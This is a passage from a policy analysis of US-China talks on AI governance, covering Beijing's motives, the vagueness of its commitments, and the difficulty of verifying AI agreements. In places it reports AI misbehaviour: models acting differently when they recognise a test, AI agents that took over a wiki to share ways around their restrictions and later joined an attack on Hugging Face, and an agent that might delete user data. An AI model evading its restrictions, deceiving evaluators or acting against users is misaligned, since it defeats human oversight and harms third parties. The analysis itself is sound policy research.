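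Beijing is not known to have explained why it did not sign the Paris Call, and France may not have asked it to. China signed at Bletchley, which was also a small meeting led by Western governments, so the Call's content is a likelier obstacle than the group behind it. Governments at Bletchley and the first Paris meeting mostly agreed on principles, whereas the Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and lists verification among the urgent tasks. An objection to these specifics would be consistent with China's caution about specific texts on military AI. But the Paris Call is still mild and sets no shared limits on risk, so China's absence is weak evidence of whether it would accept firmer rules from a body it trusted more.

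On the same day, Guo was in Beijing inviting more countries to join WAICO.

### What the talks with Washington are for

Beijing may see its talks with Washington as a first step toward wider rules. Climate policy offers a precedent. In November 2014 Xi and President Barack Obama jointly announced what each country would do about its emissions, and just over a year later nearly every government adopted the Paris Agreement. Xi grouped AI with climate change at Woodside and Lima.

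The official text that best supports this view is the Chinese readout from Lima, which mentions the UN resolutions alongside the two countries' own AI dialogue. The semi-official account Yuyuan Tantian has also proposed giving more countries a voice, but no ministry has endorsed its agenda. The strongest evidence against this view is China's abstention a year later, when the General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. China had grounds to object to what the resolution added to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is not known to have offered the Assembly a narrower text that repeated what it had already accepted from Biden.

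The climate precedent also has a weakness. In 2014 both governments were already in UN negotiations with a deadline, and both wanted a result. There is no such negotiation for AI, and the United States rejects the idea of one.

Another interpretation is that the talks are about stability between two great powers, separate from global governance. A military hotline can work without other countries joining it, and the incident channel could be similar. The list of results that China's State Council published in September fits this interpretation best, since its passage on AI gives other countries no role.

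The Shenzhen readout is the strongest evidence against separating China's talks with the United States from its call for all countries to govern AI. In it, Xi repeated the phrase on human control that he had addressed to all countries in July. The drafters had no need to include it if they saw the talks as purely bilateral. In September, Xi had also asked Trump to work with him against misuse of AI, which can come from criminals anywhere and threatens many other countries.

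Or Beijing may value the talks mainly for what they imply about China's rank. The best official evidence for this reading is that Xi, at the White House, called the two countries "leading nations in artificial intelligence." On at least one measure, the two are well ahead of all other countries, but China is far behind the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else.

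Mao Ning's statement in June that AI "should not be owned by major countries" is the strongest evidence against this reading. Chinese leaders have also long declined the title "Group of Two," or "G2," which would go with such a rank. Premier Wen Jiabao told Obama in 2009 that China did not agree with the idea, and Beijing did not take up the term when Trump revived it before the Busan summit.

Statements like Mao's can't rule out the status reading, though, because speaking for developing countries also raises China's standing. A government that cared only about status might well say both things, each to a different audience. Evidence against that reading would have to be an action that hurt Beijing's prestige, such as reporting an embarrassing accident with a Chinese model.

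The interpretation based on stability between the two powers best fits what the governments have set up so far. Status helps explain why Xi keeps naming the two countries side by side. The first interpretation describes something neither government has begun, but China will have an early chance to act on it when the UN Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. China could propose a definition of a serious AI incident there for other governments to amend. The United States might refuse to present the definition jointly, but China could present it alone.

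### How it may look from developing countries

At the Shanghai conference in July, Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua. He was praising WAICO, but his statement applies equally to an arrangement between two powers.

Developing countries have reasons to want a US-China agreement anyway. An escaped model could disrupt banks or hospitals in countries that have no influence over the company that built it, so they would gain from any agreement that made this less likely. Calmer relations between the two powers could also ease the pressure on them to choose a side. Some are already avoiding that choice. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO and has also joined the US-led Pax Silica. The rivalry is already hurting others. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, and all three fall under Washington's new license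 requirement for advanced chips.

However, their governments often ask for other things before safety. In consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building highest, while most others put safety first. The co-chairs' summary of that meeting stresses that developing countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as use it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Talks between Washington and Beijing offer these countries no part in governing AI.

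The two sets of promises could also conflict. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that companies should stop releasing open-source models above a certain level of ability. This would be a reasonable step toward human control, but a Kenyan company planning to build a Swahili medical service on the next Chinese model would lose access to it. Kenya would have had no vote on the agreement, even though it is a founding member of WAICO. Its government could point out that in the 2023 Initiative China called for making AI available to the public "under open-source terms."

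China once held this suspicion itself. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and China denounced it as an attempt to preserve their nuclear monopoly. For decades China also criticized the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and it didn't join until 1992. Those treaties made the world safer in some ways but also favored the countries that already had the weapons. A government in Africa or Latin America could reasonably expect AI rules written in Washington and Beijing to have the same mixed effect.

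In the Chair's Statement, the Shanghai organizers called for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale" against terrorist and criminal abuse of AI, but the incident channel agreed in September connects only two governments. China could share warnings more widely without waiting for a treaty. When Beijing receives a warning about compromised servers in a third country, it could ask Washington for consent to pass the warning on to that country's government.

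## Are the statements sincere, and what would they bind China to?

As of September 2026, Xi's statement that "AI must be kept under human control" would bind China to almost nothing. It sets no deadline and doesn't define control, so nobody could show that China had broken it. Xi's sincerity is harder to judge because outsiders can't observe his motives. They can only work out what China would do under each possible motive and compare that with what it has done.

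### Five tests of a commitment

One government can rely on another's promise only if both know who must do what, to which systems, by when, and who will check. The table applies these tests to Xi's sentence, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and the incident channel. For comparison, it also includes China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes.

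| | Xi's sentence, September 2026 | Lima statement, 2024 | Incident channel, 2026 | Generative AI rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Unclear | Both governments, by implication | Both governments; no offices named | Companies whose public AI services could sway opinion |
| On which systems? | "AI" | Any that bear on the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any that cause an "AI incident," undefined | The models behind those services |
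| Doing what? | Not specified | Leaving the decision to humans | Setting up a line, with no duty to use it | Registering the model and passing a security assessment |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date | Before release |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though each side would notice an unanswered call | Chinese regulators |

Xi's sentence passes none of the tests, unless "AI" counts as an answer to the second. His version in Shenzhen was better because he named China and the United States and said they should strengthen communication and coordination, though a few extra phone calls would be enough to satisfy that.

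The Lima statement passes the first three tests but cannot be checked, because no outsider can see how a government decides to launch. The incident channel is the easiest of the three to check, because either side could place a test call. But it has no start date, and *Urgent* (2026), Xinhua's first bulletin on the agreement, gives none.

The last column shows that Chinese officials can write a rule that passes every test when they want to. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rule requires a company to show that its model upholds "core socialist values," avoids discrimination, and is adequately transparent and reliable, among other things. Nothing on their list requires the company to show that people can shut the model down.

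Specific terms help, but they aren't enough. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The terms were clear, but no neutral party checked compliance, and within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that nine specialists at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, made before the September summit. One of them, Elly Rostoum, doubts that the 2015 deal ever had teeth and says that any it had are "pretty much gone now."

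Even a vague sentence from Xi has some force, because once he has used a set phrase, Chinese officials can't openly oppose it and foreigners can quote it back to them. For example, an American negotiator could ask which Chinese agency has the power to stop a model that its developer has lost control of. A Chinese official would find it awkward to reply that this is none of Washington's business, because Xi has said that the two countries should ensure human control together.

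### What specialists would add

On October 6, 2026, three specialists discussed the next steps at the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, all three wanted something more modest than a treaty (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment have suggested forms of cooperation that would not require either country to limit itself. Chan proposed "selective sharing," in which the two governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and postpone the argument over what each side must disclose. Sheehan favored technical exchanges in which engineers could compare ways of measuring loss-of-control risks, building test environments that a model cannot escape, and testing systems that may behave differently once they recognize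 a test.

James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model. He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines. Chan thought the November meeting, which has no public record, could feasibly produce a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents.

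The legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), an essay published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on November 24, 2026. He calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He sees what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system as the natural next topic. He says an idea that has become policy in the United States stands in the way.

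Abiri's proposal would supply most of what Xi's sentence lacks. An invented example might read: "From July 2027, each government will require its companies to show, before releasing any model above an agreed level of ability, that operators can shut it down, and will send the test results to the other government." That passes all five tests. It would also require the two countries to agree on the level of ability and to share information that they now protect.

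Chinese and Western scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have already agreed on limits more specific than anything their governments have signed. Their 2024 statement from Beijing set "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Zhang and colleagues report that in September 2024 an international group called on governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness." The signers included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national committee on AI governance. That committee put "always under human control" into China's 2021 ethical norms for AI.

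Seven months after the scientists' appeal, Xi asked the Politburo for risk warning and emergency response systems. The scientists may not have prompted his request, since the 2021 norms had already called for emergency preparations. But some of the Chinese government's advisers on AI clearly worry about catastrophe.

### Does Beijing fear losing control?

Emily Otto, another of the CEPA specialists, thinks both countries have an interest in solving the control problem. She argues that if AI systems began to improve themselves and followed imprecise instructions in a catastrophic direction, either government would "frantically try to stop it." Her argument is about what China's leaders should want, and they may not see it that way.

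If Chinese officials mean what they say about keeping AI under human control, they would also be preparing at home, where they have no foreign audience to impress. They would make companies test models for loss of control before releasing them.

Chinese authorities have done a good deal to prepare for AI emergencies at home. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. When Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency response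 center warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. That would be a small case of AI acting against its user's wishes, though the regulators justified the restrictions mainly by data security.

They have not done the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt "frontier safety policies." Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, and which safeguards it will add, or what work it will stop, if a model has them. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, including a pledge to test models before release. But in a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested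 its models for self-replication and kept the results private.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what the two countries write for their own readers, which makes their study useful for judging sincerity. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, excluding international declarations. Researchers who read both languages read these line by line and sorted 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations by the risk or type of regulation concerned. They graded how closely the two countries agreed on each topic.

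| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Bias, weak cybersecurity, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities | Audits, licensing, watermarks, testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability |

Loss of control falls under dangerous capabilities, where agreement was only moderate. The researchers found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that replicates itself or evades human oversight, but American documents discussed such AI far more. Chinese evaluators also tended to treat dangerous knowledge as a kind of forbidden content. One state institute listed hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography.

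The study is dated, because China has since written loss of control into its safety framework, and many of the American quotations came from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers also judged the degree of agreement by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the quotations. Even so, the study suggests that Xi's theme was a minor one in Chinese domestic documents only two years before he took it to the White House.

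Kevin Allison, also of CEPA, says Beijing's "overriding concern" is protecting the Communist Party. Channing Lee makes a similar argument in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee responds to Xi's phrase by asking "whose control?" Lee thinks Chinese officials weigh speed against control, whereas Americans weigh it against safety. By control, Lee says, the officials mainly mean the Party's control over information and social order.

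Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen described six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring, and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing AI development. The cabinet's "AI+" plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

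China has made its rules on content binding and left loss of control mostly to guidance, as one would expect if the Party put its own security first. The leaders may still fear a runaway system, which would threaten the Party too, but so far they have treated it as the less urgent danger.

### Chips and the race

Lewis thinks Xi wants to "extract concessions from Trump at minimal cost," and looser chip controls would be the obvious concession. Roytburg lists them among Xi's top requests for the September visit. The two governments hold their AI talks inside their trade negotiations, which makes such a deal easy. Two weeks before the summit, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest.

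Beijing agreed to the incident channel while Washington's controls were still in place. A government using safety as leverage would hold back cooperation until Washington eased them.

China may also want American chips less than this theory assumes. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Chinese authorities don't want to build AI on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that they would rather use weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. This argument supports the looser controls MacCarthy favors, and China's angry response to the November chip rule shows that access still matters to it. But if he is even partly right, China would have little reason to feign concern about AI safety just to get the controls relaxed.

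A related suspicion is that China talks about control in order to slow American companies down. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. This came close to testing the suspicion, because a government that wanted to hold back American laboratories should have welcomed the essay. Instead, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

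Beijing's rejection of Amodei's slowdown plan doesn't clearly show that its statements are insincere, because Amodei had attached conditions. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. As a whole, the plan would have slowed China more than the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any agreement on pace that leaves it permanently in second place. China might therefore have rejected the plan even if it sincerely feared losing control of AI.

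A fairer test would be whether China proposes a slowdown on its own terms. Xi has not asked for a pause in any of the leaders' meetings. China also has less reason to want one while it is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence, which China Daily cites, put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from about 15 percent early in the year.

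Beijing has a similar suspicion about Washington. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

### Standing, and mixed motives

Lewis also says Xi wants to "reassert China's status as a peer to the US." Roytburg says Xi's words at the White House, which closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump rejected limits. The timing helped Xi, but he had no need to borrow the phrase, since Chinese officials had been using it for years.

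If standing were China's main aim, it would favor prominent occasions and promises that commit it to little, and it would publicize every sign that Washington agreed with it. It has certainly done the first, but it has passed up chances to do the second. The Chinese readouts of the May summit left out AI, and Beijing took no credit for the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced in November, which a government concerned mostly with its image would have publicized.

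The most likely explanation is that different parts of the government have different motives. In Lee's rough breakdown, the state security ministry and the internet regulator care most about control, while the planning and industry ministries care most about speed. A smaller group around the science ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory studies the dangers of the most advanced models but has much less influence. Lee adds that these categories overlap, since the industry ministry helped write the content labeling rules.

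An explanation with this many motives can fit almost any behavior, so it needs a prediction that could fail. If it is right, China will cooperate where no powerful agency loses much, such as on sharing warnings about incidents or pursuing criminals who use AI. It will avoid steps that would make a powerful agency lose a lot, such as delaying a leading Chinese model until it passes a shutdown test. China's behavior has fit this prediction so far. If Beijing did delay such a model, without relief from chip restrictions or a summit at which to publicize the delay, fear of losing control would become by far the best explanation.

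### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Cold War arms treaties relied heavily on satellites. In the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems, each side promised to use its own "national technical means," mostly satellites, and not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft AI treaty that reuses this language.

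This kind of inspection is well suited to missiles because a silo is large, takes months to build, and doesn't move. Inspectors can also count missiles without learning how to make one. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it onto a drive and carry it away.

Suppose the two countries had adopted the invented promise above, and American inspectors wanted to check whether a Chinese company was keeping it. They would first have to find the computers. Satellites can spot many large data centers because they need a lot of power and cooling, but a company could hide a site or divide the work among several. The inspectors would then have to learn what the computers were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "a large leap" from finding a data center to knowing its use, because a building full of chips looks the same from above whether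 it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. To find out, the inspectors would need records or access to the site, and either could expose secrets.

Watching the shutdown test itself would be easier, because the company's engineers could run it in front of the inspectors without letting them copy the model. The inspectors would still have to check that the company later released the same model. They could do this without reading the model's file by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from the file and that change if anyone alters it.

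A check at release would miss whatever happened before then, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months before it releases anything. The model may also behave differently under test, as Sheehan noted at Brookings. A missile stays the same whether or not an inspector is present, but inspectors testing an AI system have to worry about deception by the system itself as well as by the government and the company.

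Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet, but they are hopeful because greater access can often substitute for better tools. For example, inspectors who can walk through a data center depend less on devices inside the chips. Nuclear inspections also provide a precedent for confidentiality, since the International Atomic Energy Agency must take "every precaution" to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns.

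Access is a political problem, and neither government seems close to solving it. China says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, and it would hardly be more open about its leading AI laboratories. American companies would object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors. Scientists from both countries could instead develop the tools together, which would give each side more reason to trust them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats this as a promising area but notes the risks that one side might learn too much about the other's technology or plant a hidden weakness in the shared tool.

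Some commitments can be checked without inspectors. Each government can read the other's published rules, and a monthly test call would show whether anyone answers the incident line. American researchers can also download China's open-source models today and test how easily they escape human control. Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading American models, because the companies don't release the files. On this narrow point China is more transparent, although researchers can learn nothing from a downloadable model about any stronger ones a company may be withholding.

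### The same doubts about Washington

The best-documented failures of human control in 2026 involved American AI. Imran Khalid describes two in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Khalid stresses that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved. Chinese companies publish less about their own tests, so similar incidents in China could have gone unreported.

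American companies' voluntary promises are also weak. Twenty companies from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and promised to publish their safety policies. Zhang and colleagues found that eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories and five others. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, meaning that a company that pauses alone achieves little if its competitors carry on.

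The United States has one rule that passes all five tests. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report to the state, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This comes closer to a binding rule on loss of control than anything in force in China. But it is a state law, so a Chinese negotiator can't treat it as a promise from the federal government.

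The Trump administration has sent conflicting signals. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," and dismissed efforts to restrain the technology as a "sick conspiracy." After the summit, he said he still intended to outpace China. In the same weeks, his Treasury secretary proposed an incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng. Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up."

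Americans have also given reasons for the talks that have little to do with a shared duty. In July, former US officials argued that the AI talks serve American security because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted intelligence more than safety.

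Treasury Secretary Bessent says Trump himself directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If so, the talks have the president's authority, and Trump's public remarks may be meant for voters and the industry. But Chinese officials are used to judging a statement by the speaker's rank, so they should give more weight to Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" than to Bessent's efforts to negotiate about it.
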